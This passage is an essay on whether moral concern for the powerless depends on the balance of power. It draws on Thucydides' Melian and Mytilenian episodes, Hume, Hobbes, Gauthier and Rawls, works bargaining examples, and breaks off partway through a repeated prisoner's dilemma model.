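# Does moral concern for the weak depend on power?

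## What it means to say that moral concern depends on power

Some people care about beings who can neither help nor harm them, such as prisoners of war, people with profound disabilities, strangers on another continent and farm animals. Philosophers, historians, evolutionary theorists and psychologists disagree about where this concern comes from and how much it depends on the balance of power. On one view, it is a product of safety and wealth, and people extend it to outsiders when they have enough of both and withdraw it when they don't. On another, the strong restrain themselves only toward those who can retaliate or be useful, so an agent with no equals in power would have no reason for restraint.

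Thucydides, the Athenian historian of the war between Athens and Sparta (431–404 BC), gives a classic statement of the rival view. In 416 BC Athens and its allies sent 38 ships and about 3,400 soldiers to Melos, an Aegean island that Spartan colonists had settled and that had stayed neutral until Athens plundered its land. The Athenian envoys did not claim any right to be there, either by citing their past service against Persia or by pretending that Melos had wronged them. They asked the Melians not to appeal to justice either, since "right, as the world goes, is only in question between equals in power" (English translation hosted by Fordham University).

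The Melians answered that fairness was in Athens's own interest. Everyone in danger gains from being able to appeal to it, they argued, and Athens would want this "common protection" for itself when its empire fell. The envoys accepted that risk. Sparta worried them less than their own subjects, who would take an independent Melos as proof that Athens was afraid. The envoys also said that gods and men rule wherever they can, and that the Melians would do the same with the same power. Melos refused to submit, but surrendered the following winter after a siege. The Athenians killed the adult men they captured, sold the women and children as slaves and sent five hundred colonists to live there. Thucydides was in exile at the time, so the speeches are his reconstruction.

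Eleven years later Athens lost its fleet. The Athenian soldier and historian Xenophon writes in his *Hellenica* that nobody in the city slept the night the news arrived, because people expected to suffer what they had done to the Melians and others. Lysander, the Spartan admiral, gathered the surviving Melians and gave them back their island.

### Caring about a being and treating it well

Moral concern means giving weight to another being's interests for that being's own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* says that a being has moral status if and only if it matters morally, to some degree, for its own sake. Concern is therefore an attitude someone has toward a being, while the being can have moral status even if nobody notices it. *Moral Status* gives a stricter analysis, in which obligations about how to treat a being must rest on that being's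 interests, which is why paintings and cars have no moral status however carefully people treat them.

A moral circle is the set of beings to whom a person or a society extends moral concern. Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues (2018), in *Toward a Psychology of Moral Expansiveness*, take the term from the philosopher Peter Singer. Early studies asked people to sort beings as in or out. Crimston and colleagues instead use four zones, scored from 3 for beings whose welfare the respondent feels obliged to ensure down to 0 for beings with no moral standing. Respondents tend to put family and friends at the centre, then their own group, then other groups, then highly sentient animals. They often place villains outside the circle. *The hidden complexity of "moral circles"* raises the further problem of whether the circle belongs to an individual or a society, and whether attitudes or behaviour determine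 its boundary. These distinctions matter here because a law against cruelty can remain in force after the feeling that produced it has faded.

Strategic capacities are a being's abilities to benefit others by cooperating or to harm them by resisting. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), use the term for what animals and some severely disabled people lack. A being's strategic capacities also depend on whom it faces. The Melians, for example, twice captured part of the Athenian siege line but were still defeated.

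Two agents can treat a weak being equally well, one because it cares about the being and the other because it benefits from doing so. Thucydides' *The Mitylenian Debate* describes a case from 427 BC, after Mytilene, an ally of Athens on the island of Lesbos, had revolted and lost. The Athenian assembly voted in anger to kill every adult man in the city and enslave the women and children, and it sent a ship with the order. By the next morning, many citizens thought the decree horribly cruel and wanted a second vote. Cleon, who had won the first vote, told them that compassion is due to those who can return it.

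Diodotus argued for mercy, but he too asked the assembly to set pity aside. He said that rebels who knew surrender meant death would hold out to the last, leaving Athens to pay for long sieges and win ruined towns that yielded no revenue. He also warned that the common people in the allied cities, who so far sided with Athens, would go over to the oligarchs. His motion won narrowly, and a second ship arrived just in time to stop the massacre, though Athens still executed more than a thousand men as ringleaders. We don't know how many voters pitied the Mytilenians and how many were thinking of the revenue. Their motives made no difference to the people saved that day, but voters who cared only about revenue would have had no reason to spare a city that had none to give.

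Philosophers have used arguments like Diodotus's to defend the good treatment of beings much weaker than a rebel city. On one reading, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Immanuel Kant opposed cruelty to animals because it might train people to be cruel to humans. Another argument is that we should treat infants tenderly because neglected infants may grow into adults who mistreat the rest of us. These may be good reasons, but they are for the sake of other people, not the animal or the infant. We can distinguish them from moral concern by removing the benefit to others, in thought or in fact, and seeing whether the good treatment continues.

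### Three claims that people run together

"Concern for the weak depends on power" can be a claim about origin, survival or justification. The origin claim is that concern for the weak arose because those who showed it had some advantage, such as wealth, safety or dominance. The survival claim is that the concern would fade if they lost that advantage. The justification claim is that nobody is morally obliged to restrain themselves toward a being without power, whatever they feel about it.

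Suppose that during a boom, when money is easy to find, a country starts paying for the lifelong care of people with profound disabilities who will never work, vote or fight. It keeps paying through a later famine, even though this leaves everyone else significantly worse off. Suppose also that the people in its care had a right to that care all along. In this case, the origin claim is true, but the claims about survival and justification are false.

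In a different version of the history, poor villagers founded the scheme out of religious conviction. Their descendants grew rich, got used to paying for it out of surplus, and dropped it in the first bad slump, wronging the people who relied on it. In this version, only the survival claim is true.

Or suppose that the villagers founded the scheme in poverty and kept it going through every slump, but that under the correct moral theory, only those who can help or harm others have moral claims. Then only the justification claim is true. The care is a lasting gift, but ending it would wrong nobody.

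Each step from one claim to another therefore needs an extra premise. The step from origin to survival assumes that whatever started the concern still sustains it, but habit, law or conviction may have taken over. The step from survival to justification is weaker still, since a debtor who runs out of money still owes the debt. The step from origin to justification needs a debunking argument, which is an argument that a belief loses its support once we learn that its causes had nothing to do with its truth.

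An example from Buchanan and Powell shows how a change can be a moral improvement even if moral concern didn't cause it. In AD 212 the emperor Caracalla extended Roman citizenship to all free adult men in Rome's territories. Some historians suspect that he wanted more tax, more recruits and less unrest. Buchanan and Powell still count the edict as a moral improvement, but they reserve the term moral progress "in the robust sense" for changes that people's moral capacities help to bring about.

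The envoys at Melos made different claims at different points in the talks. Their statement that right is in question only between equals sounds like the justification claim, although the words "as the world goes" allow a milder reading, on which they were only reporting how states behave. They also said that everyone rules where they can, which is a generalisation about conduct. A single strong state that held back out of concern for the weak would refute it.

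### Three hypotheses about how the strong behave

The claims about origin and survival are matters of fact, and three hypotheses bear on them.

According to the security hypothesis, concern for outsiders spreads when people are safe and well off, and shrinks when they are not. Buchanan and Powell offer a modern version of this hypothesis. They use the term "inclusivist morality" for a morality that gives standing to outsiders and to beings without strategic capacities. They call this morality a "luxury good" and expect it to erode if harsh conditions return, or if enough people come to believe that they have returned. The harsh conditions they describe include physical danger, a high threat from parasites, fierce competition between groups for resources, and a lack of institutions for peaceful cooperation.

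The rough-equality hypothesis is that the strong restrain themselves only toward those who can resist them or are useful to them. The Athenian envoys held a similar view, and David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that creatures too weak to make humans feel their resentment could expect gentle treatment from them but not justice. Some writers draw hope from the same idea. The philosopher Philip Kitcher, as Buchanan and Powell report, argues that gross inequality cannot last now that the poor increasingly have the technology for violent retaliation. Buchanan and Powell answer that the costs of neglecting the world's poorest people fall mostly on the poorest, and that exploited groups often cannot make enough trouble to change anything. Their answer challenges the claim that the poor have enough power to end gross inequality, but it is compatible with the rough-equality hypothesis.

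The selection hypothesis is that sustained competition removes moral concern that puts its holder at a disadvantage, without anyone having to calculate anything. An early human group that refused to exploit animals would have given up meat, hides and labour. A group that applied its moral rules to outsiders would have exposed itself to attack by groups that did not, and passed up chances to exploit weaker neighbours. Over time, less scrupulous groups would replace such groups. Buchanan and Powell describe these disadvantages, but they treat the spread of inclusivist morality despite them as evidence that selection leaves much unexplained.

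The hypotheses come apart most clearly over a very strong and safe agent that meets a being which can neither help nor harm it.

| Hypothesis | What it makes concern or restraint depend on | Prediction for this case |
|---|---|---|
| Security | How safe and well off the agent is | Concern is more likely than anywhere else, because fear and scarcity no longer hold it down |
| Rough equality | What the other being can do to the agent or for it | No restraint: the agent takes what it wants and ignores the rest |
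| Selection | Whether the agent still has competitors | Costly concern disappears if rivals remain; if none remain, nothing removes it and nothing guarantees it |

The security and rough-equality hypotheses make opposite predictions about dominant agents. An agent that becomes dominant has less to fear, and the beings around it have less to bargain with. On the security hypothesis, fear and want usually crowd out concern for the weak, so dominance removes an obstacle to it. On the rough-equality hypothesis, fear and want usually produce restraint, so dominance removes the only protection the weak had. Cases in which the strong party is itself in danger are much less informative, because both hypotheses predict, for example, that a starving garrison will treat helpless prisoners badly.

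Melos is not a clean test, because the security hypothesis can explain the massacre as easily as the rough-equality hypothesis can. The Athenian envoys said that they were afraid of revolt, so Athens was less secure than its fleet suggests. The Athenians also did not see Melos as quite harmless, because its independence set an example for the empire's subjects.

The two hypotheses are also less absolute than they look in the table. Without the word "only", the rough-equality hypothesis would make the power of the weak one reason for restraint among several, and it would no longer conflict with the security hypothesis. The security hypothesis describes people who already have some capacity for concern. Safety may let them show it, but would not create it in an agent that had none.

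### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Only philosophical argument bears directly on the justification claim, since counting massacres or acts of mercy cannot settle whether the powerless have valid claims. Argument can also expose a missing premise in an inference from how moral concern arose to whether it is justified, but it cannot predict what a dominant state or person will do.

Formal models specify agents' goals and show which conduct would serve them. A model may show that an agent that cares nothing for the weak sometimes benefits from sparing them. That is a result about restraint, not moral concern. Buchanan and Powell object that game-theoretic work on morality assumes that morality is purely strategic, and so misses what most needs explaining.

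History offers real reversals of power, with stakes that researchers could not create, but the motives of those involved are hard to establish. When Athens surrendered in 404 BC, Corinth and Thebes wanted the city destroyed, and Sparta, now the strongest power in Greece, refused. Ancient writers give different reasons for sparing Athens. In Xenophon's account, which appears in Livius' *Xenophon on the surrender of Athens*, the Spartans would not enslave a city that had done so much for Greece in its time of greatest danger. Polyaenus, a much later collector of military stratagems whose text Attalus hosts, has Lysander argue that without Athens the neighbouring city of Thebes would grow too strong. In Plutarch's *Life of Lysander*, a man at a banquet sang a chorus from Euripides' *Electra*, and the allied leaders, moved to compassion, felt it would be cruel to destroy a city that produced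 such poets. In Polyaenus's version, Athens survived because it was useful, as the rough-equality hypothesis predicts. Xenophon's and Plutarch's versions count against that hypothesis.

Researchers can use surveys to ask people directly about their motives, and surveys cover many more people than the chronicles do. Crimston and colleagues found that people with wider moral circles were more willing to donate money or a kidney and to volunteer. But survey answers are self-reports, and if safe and prosperous respondents have wider circles, something else that goes with prosperity may be the cause.

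Researchers deal with that difficulty by running experiments that change one thing at a time. In work that Crimston and colleagues review, people who were about to eat meat were less inclined to include animals in their moral circle. But the measured size of the circle also changes easily for reasons unrelated to power or need. According to the same review, it is larger when people decide whom to exclude rather than whom to include, and when they have to name three members rather than fifteen. The experimental effects are also short-lived by design, and no laboratory can give a volunteer lasting and unchallengeable power over others, which is the situation where the security and rough-equality hypotheses differ.

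## Philosophers on whether the weak have claims of justice

Philosophers who think that the powerless have no claims of justice usually start from the theory of mutual advantage, on which people adopt rules of justice because each person does better with them than without them. This implies that the rules bind only parties who each gain from having them, so a being that others can safely rob has no claims of justice. On the rival view, subject-centred justice, a being has such claims because of what it is, regardless of what it can do for others or to them.

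### Justice as a truce

Plato's *Republic*, written in the fourth century BC, contains an early statement of the view that justice is an agreement for mutual advantage. Plato's brother Glaucon puts the case to Socrates, adding that he doesn't believe it but has never heard anyone defend justice as well as he would like. On this view, people gain by wronging others but lose more by being wronged. Those who have experienced both, and who lack the power to do wrong without suffering it, agree neither to do wrong nor to suffer it, and they call whatever the agreement commands "just". A man who had the power to wrong others safely would never enter such an agreement, "for he would be mad" (trans. Paul Shorey, *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1930).

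Glaucon illustrates this with a story about a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible. The shepherd seduces the queen, kills the king and takes the throne. Glaucon says that a just man with such a ring would behave no better. The ring removes the fear of punishment without changing the man's character, so it is a good way to test whether only fear was holding him back. But Glaucon only asserts the answer, whereas experimenters can now observe how people treat recipients who cannot respond. Socrates replies that injustice ruins the unjust person's soul. Even if he is right, this gives the ring's owner a reason to spare other people for his own sake rather than theirs.

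Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), based a similar argument on the claim that people's bodies are so nearly equal that the weakest can kill the strongest "either by secret machination or by confederacy with others". If two people want the same thing and cannot share it, they become enemies, and each has reason to strike first. Nobody, however strong or clever, can count on living to old age. Hobbes concluded that it is rational for each person to give up the right to do as they please, provided that others do the same. He thought that nothing anyone does is unjust until there is a common power to enforce such terms. Hume, in *An Enquiry into the Sources of Morals* (Jonathan Bennett's modern-English version of a work from 1751), pointed out that this view was older than Hobbes, since Plato had tried to refute something very like it.

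In Hobbes's argument, the strong have a reason to make peace with the weak only because the weak are dangerous to them. Hobbes accepted that the strong would have no such reason if the weak posed no danger. In a later chapter of *Leviathan*, he derived God's right to rule from God's irresistible power, and added that a man with such power would have had no reason not to rule by it. He didn't think any such man existed, but a state can come much closer to irresistible power over a small neighbour than one person can over another, especially if the neighbour has no allies to help it, as when Melos hoped in vain for Spartan help against Athens.

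### Hume's creatures who cannot resist

Hume, in *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, imagined people in different circumstances and asked whether justice would still be useful to them. If nature supplied everything anyone could want, people would have no reason to divide things into mine and yours. If everyone cared about others as much as about themselves, they would not need promises. After a shipwreck, people may seize whatever will keep them alive, and a good man stranded among ruffians may arm himself with anyone's sword. Hume concluded that people are obliged to be just only because justice is useful to the public, and that the obligation is suspended when justice becomes useless.

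Hume imagined a species of rational creatures living among humans, so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought the laws of humanity would require us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us. They could have no rights or property against us. They would have to hand over whatever we wanted, and only our compassion would limit what we did.

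Suppose the creatures farm a fertile valley and we want the land. We would have to use them gently, so we could not starve them or beat them for sport. But the valley would not be theirs, and on Hume's view we would do them no injustice if we moved them kindly to a poorer place. His position is therefore milder than the Athenian envoys', because he thinks cruelty to the creatures would be wrong. He denies only that they have a claim of their own that we must respect whether or not we feel kindly toward them.

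Hume discussed three cases. He thought humans plainly stand in this relation to animals. He wrote that Europeans' great superiority over the "barbarous Indians" of America "tempted" them to imagine themselves in the same position, and that they threw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". In many nations, he said, men reduce women to a similar slavery. Men acting together are strong enough to maintain this everywhere, but women can commonly "break the confederacy" through charm and persuasion, and so share the rights of society.

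The word "tempted" implies that Hume thought the Europeans were mistaken, though he didn't say how. They may have underestimated what Native Americans could do to them. *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* (Zagorac 2015) reports Simon Hope's argument that Hume wrote of another species because he thought no such gap in power could open between humans. Martha Nussbaum reads Hume as excluding women and people with disabilities as well as animals. Hume's remarks on women fit either reading, but he explains their rights by a power they turn out to have, and doesn't say that men would owe them justice without it.

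In Hume's earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, the conditions for justice were moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness. According to Baier's *Hume on Resentment* (1980), Hume added the limit on inequality in the *Enquiry* because he had been thinking about women. The *Treatise* had described how social conventions impose special duties of chastity on women, which raised the question of whether women were parties to those conventions or men had imposed them. Baier describes the weak creatures as having "quasi-social" relations with their masters. They can obey, give up possessions and resent their position, but they have no part in making the rules.

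Baier also points out that a being may benefit from rules it had no part in making. Children don't make laws, but adults can give them legal rights. On her most charitable reading, Hume means only that the weak cannot depend on the rules of the strong to protect them. This would turn his claim about what the weak are owed into a prediction about how the strong will behave. The prediction is more plausible, but it doesn't fit the passage very well, because Hume says that the creatures could not "possess any right or property".

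How much protection the weak have would then depend on humanity, Hume's name for our disinterested preference that others be happy rather than miserable. Zagorac explains that it requires nothing in return. People can feel it for strangers, the dead and characters in a play. She objects that it "feels extensive, but acts narrow", because we may pity someone far away and do nothing to help. Hume's American example supports her, since the Europeans threw off humanity along with justice, although on his account humanity was supposed to remain when justice did not apply.

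Hume's view also combines parts of the security and rough-equality hypotheses. He wrote that in a world of complete abundance every social virtue except justice would "flourish, and receive tenfold encrease", so he expected people to be kinder when they lack nothing. He also thought that people gradually extend justice from families to societies and then to other nations, as they find it useful to deal with one another. People could therefore become kinder as they grow more comfortable, yet still extend justice only to those who are useful or dangerous. But in Hume's world of abundance nobody needs anything the weak have, so it tells us little about a rich and dominant people who still want the valley.

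Some philosophers think Hume can give a better answer than this. Cruise (2020), in *The Elements of a Humean Theory of Justice*, reads him as saying that justice comes from conventions that solve shared problems in a way we would approve of from what Hume calls the general point of view. This is roughly the view of someone who sets aside their own interests and sympathises with everyone a convention affects. Cruise thinks a Humean can use this to explain what is wrong with oppression, which critics such as Brian Barry and Nussbaum deny. A spectator who sympathised with the people in the valley might well condemn a rule that let us take it. But the weak would then owe their protection to the spectator's sympathy rather than to their own ability to resist, and a Humean who argues this way has given up the claim that only rough equals can have rights.

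### Gauthier's bargainers

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier gave mutual advantage its most developed modern form in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). As Moore explains, Gauthier aimed to derive morality from the "non-moral premises of rational choice". He imagines agents who each try to get as much as possible of what they want and take no interest in one another's interests. He argues that the constraints these agents would agree to are the constraints of morality.

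One difficulty is explaining why such an agent would keep an agreement once the other side had done its part. Gauthier distinguishes a straightforward maximiser, who cheats whenever cheating benefits them, from a constrained maximiser, who keeps agreements with people likely to keep theirs. He argues that constrained maximisers do better because other people can partly tell who is likely to cheat and refuse to cooperate with them.

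Suppose that cheating a cooperator is worth 1, cooperating with one is worth 2/3, refusing to deal is worth 1/3 and being cheated is worth 0, and that half the population are constrained maximisers. Let *p* be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other, and *q* the chance that a cheat fools one of them. A constrained maximiser can then expect 1/3 + *p*/6 − *q*/6, while a cheat can expect 1/3 + *q*/3, so the constrained maximiser does better only if *p* is more than three times *q*. This already puts some of the weak at a disadvantage, because someone who is easy to fool, such as a young child, raises *q* for anyone dealing with them and so makes cheating them more attractive.

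Gauthier's contract is hypothetical, and Eggers argues that contractarians therefore need not exclude someone, such as a comatose patient, just because that person cannot consent to a real one. Gauthier's theory excludes a being when others would gain nothing by including it. He accepted this consequence, and wrote that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities fall "beyond the pale" of a morality based on mutual benefit.

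Bargaining power also determines what the weaker parties who remain inside the agreement receive. Suppose two parties can produce 100 units together. Each party's fallback is what it would get without an agreement, and the surplus is what remains of the 100 units after both receive their fallbacks. If the parties value units equally and each could in principle claim the whole surplus, Gauthier's bargaining rule splits the surplus in half.

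| Situation | Fallback of the strong party | Fallback of the weak party | Surplus | Result of bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither uses force | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60 and 40 |
| The strong party can use force | 90 | 5 | 5 | 92.5 and 7.5 |
| Force pays even better | 98 | 5 | None | No agreement benefits both |

In the last case the fallbacks add up to 103, which is more than the 100 units the two could produce by agreement. This could happen if, for example, the strong party can force the weak one to work longer hours than it would freely accept. The strong party would need at least 98 units from an agreement to be no worse off, which would leave at most 2 for the weak party, and the weak party already has 5 without one. No agreement could benefit both, so on a pure bargaining theory there are no principles of justice between them and the strong party does the weak one no injustice.

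The strong party's share of any agreement is half the total of 100 plus its own fallback minus the weak party's. It can gain by raising its own fallback or lowering the weak party's. Suppose its peaceful fallback is 40 and the weak party's is 20, but it can burn the weak party's crops, which would cut the weak party's fallback to 5. Burning the crops would gain it nothing directly, but the threat would raise its share from 60 to 67.5.

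### Whether Gauthier can rule out force

Gauthier didn't want a morality in which people profit from threats and slavery, so he required bargainers to start from fallbacks that satisfy a principle he called the Lockean proviso, after the philosopher John Locke. The proviso forbids people to better their own position by making someone else worse off than that person would have been in their absence. It makes an exception when harming the other person is the only way to avoid becoming worse off oneself.

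If the strong party would have had 40 and the weak party 20 without each other, the proviso resets their fallbacks to 40 and 20. The two then agree on 60 and 40, however much the strong party could have taken by force. This result is much more attractive, but Gauthier had promised to use no moral premises, so he has to show that an agent who cares only about its own aims would accept the proviso.

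One of his arguments is that rational agents won't carry out threats when doing so would harm them and gain them nothing. This may answer the threat to burn crops. It doesn't apply where the strong party gets 90 or 98 from force, because the strong party then benefits from using it.

He also argues that agreements made under coercion don't last. He imagines masters who realise that guards and whips are expensive and offer to free their slaves if they will go on serving voluntarily. Both sides would be better off than under slavery. But once freed, the slaves have no reason to go on serving, since only force made them accept such poor terms. Rational people will therefore keep only agreements that start from an uncoerced position.

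This argument works if the masters can no longer go back to using force. If they can easily do so, the freed slaves have a good reason to keep serving, and the unfair agreement can last a long time. In the example, a strong party that can get 98 units by force would get 38 fewer by accepting the proviso. It would have reason to accept only if the weak party could reduce the 98 units by more than 38, for instance through sabotage or revolt. (Repeated play between unequals can add reasons for restraint.) Gauthier's case for the proviso therefore depends on the rough equality that the proviso was supposed to make unnecessary. The proviso also constrains people only toward those they want to cooperate with, so it doesn't protect beings that have nothing to trade.

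A contractarian could defend the proviso by arguing that coercion is unfair. That is a good reason to accept it, but it is a moral reason, and someone who allows it can't then rule out moral reasons for giving claims of justice to beings who have no bargaining power.

### Rawls and the removal of bargaining power

The political philosopher John Rawls denied that a bargain of this kind could produce justice. *Contractarianism and cooperation* (Stark 2009) illustrates his objection with two people, Marty and Mary, who will receive 100 dollars if they can agree how to divide it, and nothing otherwise. Marty is desperate for money, while Mary hardly cares, and she will accept nothing less than 75 dollars. Marty takes the remaining 25 because it is better than nothing. Mary hasn't harmed or threatened him, so Gauthier's proviso has nothing to correct. Rawls would still deny that the division is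 just, because it reflects Mary's stronger bargaining position. He wrote that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice", since people accept principles of justice to avoid settling their disputes by force and cunning.

In Rawls's alternative, people choose principles behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own talents, wealth or aims in life. A party that doesn't know whether it is the strong one or the weak one can't hold out for 92.5. Rawls thought that people in this position would start from equal shares and allow inequalities of wealth only if these made the worst-off as well off as possible. In the example, they would start with 50 each. They could accept 65 for the more productive party and 55 for the other if this raised total output to 120 and no other arrangement left the worse-off party with more than 55.

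A strong party might ask why it should care what it would have chosen if it hadn't known that it was strong. Rawls has no answer that appeals only to its interests, and he wasn't looking for one. He was writing for people who already want principles that don't depend on force, and trying to work out what those would be. Someone who thinks that a moral claim has to give every agent a self-interested reason to respect it will think this begs the question. But by that standard, a debtor who could safely refuse to pay would owe nothing, and few people believe that.

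Rawls kept Hume's condition that justice applies only among people of roughly equal powers, none of whom can dominate the rest. This seems to conflict with the rest of his theory. If being a person is enough to give someone a claim of justice, it can't matter how their abilities compare with anyone else's. Stark argues that the condition has no effect in the early version of the theory, because the people choosing the principles of justice don't know their own abilities. In later work Rawls assumed instead that all citizens can cooperate fully in society.

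Stark uses this assumption to reconcile the two sides of Rawls. Rawls takes from Immanuel Kant the idea that persons are owed justice just for being persons. He takes from Hume the idea that justice involves reciprocity, but reciprocity applies only among people who can cooperate, and governs how they share what they produce together. Suppose the two producers are joined by a third person who is too disabled to work. This person would get nothing in Gauthier's bargain. On Stark's reading they have a claim of justice, but we need a different principle to decide how much they should get.

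This is a good answer to the charge that Rawls leaves disabled people out altogether, but it is less reassuring about what they would receive. Stark argues that treating their case separately need not make their claims less important. Still, the two producers could easily agree to divide everything between themselves before considering the third person. To prevent this, the principle for people who cannot cooperate would have to limit what the cooperators may divide.

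### Who counts as a person

Rawls describes persons as having two moral powers: the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of the good, meaning a view of what makes a life worthwhile. These powers don't depend on bargaining strength, but some humans with profound intellectual disabilities may lack them, and most or all animals do lack them. A theory of justice can therefore disregard bargaining strength and still leave out some of the weak.

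Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, follow Rawls's conception in an unexpected direction. They argue that neither moral power requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, and so an AI system without any feelings could in principle be a person with claims of justice. They don't think that current systems have the two powers, or that future ones will develop them unless someone designs them to. But they think that people may soon be able to build such a system, and they consider four responses:

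- add a sentience requirement to Rawls's conception
- abandon the conception
- give artificial persons the same rights as humans
- accept them as persons while rethinking what such different kinds of persons would owe one another

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar tentatively favour rethinking. Their argument shows how far this version of subject-centred justice is from a general concern for the vulnerable, since a machine that cannot suffer might have full standing while a pig has none as a person. They remark that everyone agrees pigs are sentient and "it doesn't do them much good", but they leave room for obligations to animals on other grounds.

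Tom Regan proposed a simple way to include animals in Rawls's theory. If the people behind the veil of ignorance can be ignorant of their sex and social class, they could also be ignorant of their species, and they would then choose rules that protect every species. Carruthers (1992), in *Contractualism and Animals*, replies that this would make the theory incoherent. Rawls explains morality as a set of rules that rational agents make to govern how they live with one another, and under Regan's version it is no longer clear where moral rules come from or why rational agents should care about them. Carruthers also rejects appointing trustees to speak for animals in the agreement, because he thinks this would be arbitrary and we could just as well appoint trustees for mountains and old buildings.

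The comparison with buildings is weak, because an old building has no interests for a trustee to represent, whereas a cow does. Carruthers's better point is that we would include the trustees only because we already believed that animals matter. But Rawls also builds moral beliefs into his theory. He hides people's talents behind the veil because he thinks that talents are morally arbitrary. If he can do that without making the theory circular, it isn't obvious why Regan can't do the same for species. Carruthers does show that we can't use the agreement itself to decide whom to include, so we have to decide that first.

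### Claims that don't depend on usefulness

Allen Buchanan introduced the contrast between subject-centred justice and justice as reciprocity in a 1990 paper, long before his book with Powell. He objected that if only contributors have rights, someone who cannot contribute has none, which is very hard to believe. In that paper and in later work, he also argued that the ability to contribute depends partly on how a society organises its economy. A man who cannot walk contributes little where most work is heavy farm labour, but may contribute as much as anyone where most work is done in offices. Someone who struggles to read may contribute as much as anyone on a farm but little in an office.

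A society that chooses one form of cooperation over another therefore also chooses who will count as a contributor. If only contributors have claims of justice, nobody can complain that this choice was unjust to them, because the choice itself removes the standing of the people it excludes. This is a serious problem for mutual advantage even for someone who doesn't share Buchanan's sympathies, because the theory can't be used to assess one of a society's most important decisions. However, the argument helps only people who could contribute under at least one form of cooperation.

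In *Theories of Justice* (1989), Brian Barry pointed out, as Zagorac reports, that humans would be in the position of Hume's weak creatures if they met a species with much more advanced technology. On Hume's view, justice would then immediately stop applying, even though humans themselves had not changed. Barry also thought that basing justice on mutual advantage gets its purpose backwards, because people usually think justice matters most when power is very unequal.

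A determined contractarian can accept Barry's example and say that the newcomers might well treat us as we treat animals, and that insisting we had claims of justice wouldn't stop them. But that prediction leaves open whether they would wrong us. The theory also has trouble with more ordinary cases. Suppose a man wants his neighbour's farm, and first destroys her weapons and drives away her friends. Without the proviso, he has also destroyed her claim to the farm, so robbing her becomes less unjust the more he weakens her first. I doubt anyone would accept this about their own farm.

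Martha Nussbaum, in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), argues that social contract theories confuse who makes the rules with whom the rules are for. The makers have to be able to reason and negotiate, but the rules can also benefit those who can't. A theory in which the parties choose rules for themselves treats the makers and the beneficiaries as the same group. Nussbaum starts instead from what each being needs to live with dignity, such as health, bodily safety, affection and play, and says that a just society secures a minimum of these for everyone. She applies this to people with disabilities, foreigners and animals.

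Nussbaum avoids Carruthers's complaint about trustees because she doesn't base animals' claims on an agreement. So she has to defend her view of dignity directly, to people who may not share it. She also has to say what happens when claims conflict, which is a bigger problem once wolves and deer both have them. These are real difficulties, but they concern how much each being is owed and give us no reason to think the powerless are owed nothing.

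### What contractarians can offer the weak

Contractarians have replied that their theory protects more beings than its critics suppose. On this theory, a being can have rights of its own if it can respond to how others treat it, and if its response can make them lose more than they would gain by mistreating it. The loss can be a benefit that the being withholds. A guard dog that works well for a kind owner and badly for a cruel one may therefore have such rights, but a squirrel doesn't, because it has nothing that people want and can do little to harm them.

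Some contractarians propose "protectorate status" for beings that don't qualify. A baby can't retaliate, but its parents can, and they will insist on rules against harming it. Other people accept the rules because they want to stay on good terms with the parents, or because they have babies too. On this view, the duty not to harm the baby is owed to its parents.

In the bargaining example, suppose that a third party cares about the weak party and can reduce the strong party's payoff by 50 if it uses force. Force now yields 48 instead of 98, so the strong party does better with the fair agreement, which gives it 60. If the third party loses interest, or can reduce the payoff by only 30, force yields at least 68 and the protection fails, even though the weak party's needs have not changed.

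Carruthers accepts that this kind of protection may cover little. Many people hate to see animals suffer, and he thinks we may owe it to those people not to beat a dog in the street. But he concludes that this doesn't support campaigns against factory farms, since the suffering there happens out of sight and people who find it upsetting can avoid thinking about it. He also admits that it is hard to explain on this approach why it would be wrong to torture a cat at home, where nobody would know, and that most people think cruelty is wrong because of what it does to the animal.

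People with disabilities also have another source of protection. Anyone may become disabled through illness or an accident, so everyone has a selfish reason to support rules protecting disabled people, as a form of insurance. This argument is sensible, but it works less well for disabilities that people can only be born with, because Gauthier's bargainers know who they are and so know they don't have them. Their children might be born with one, but then the protection again depends on how much parents care about their children.

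Contractarians can also accept moral standing inegalitarianism, the view that some beings have more moral standing than others. On a bargaining theory, a being's standing would depend on its own abilities and on whom it is dealing with. A farmer might have rights against a neighbour of similar strength but none against an army. This view is consistent and describes a good deal of history, but it means that the same injury to the farmer is unjust if the neighbour inflicts it and not if the army does.

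## Models of when the strong gain by sparing the weak

Gauthier's bargainers settle their terms once. Outside his theory, the strong and the weak often deal with each other for years, so the weak can respond to how the strong have treated them. Game theorists have worked out when the prospect of such a response is enough to stop a selfish agent from exploiting a partner.

### Retaliation

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two parties choose in each round whether to cooperate or to exploit. Let *T* be what the strong party gets by exploiting a partner who cooperates, *R* what it gets when both cooperate, and *P* what it gets in each round after cooperation breaks down. Exploitation is tempting because *T* is greater than *R*. But suppose the weak party cooperates until the strong party exploits it, and then never cooperates again.

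The strong party can then have *R* in every round, or *T* once and *P* from then on. Its choice depends on its discount factor, *d*, which is the weight it gives to a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 values 10 units next round as much as 9 units today. It may be impatient, or it may think there is a one in ten chance that the next round will never come. Cooperating forever is worth *R*/(1 − *d*), and exploiting is worth *T* + *dP*/(1 − *d*). Cooperation is at least as good if

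*d* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

Suppose the strong party earns 5 units in a round when it exploits its partner (*T*) and 3 when both cooperate (*R*), so it gains 2 units by exploiting its partner once. If it earns 1 unit a round after cooperation breaks down (*P*), it loses 2 units in every later round, and it will cooperate if its discount factor is at least 0.5. If *P* is 2.8, it loses only 0.2 units a round. Even without discounting, it would take ten rounds to lose what it gained, and the threshold rises to about 0.91. If *P* is 3, the strong party loses nothing when cooperation breaks down, and the threshold is 1, which no agent that discounts the future can meet.

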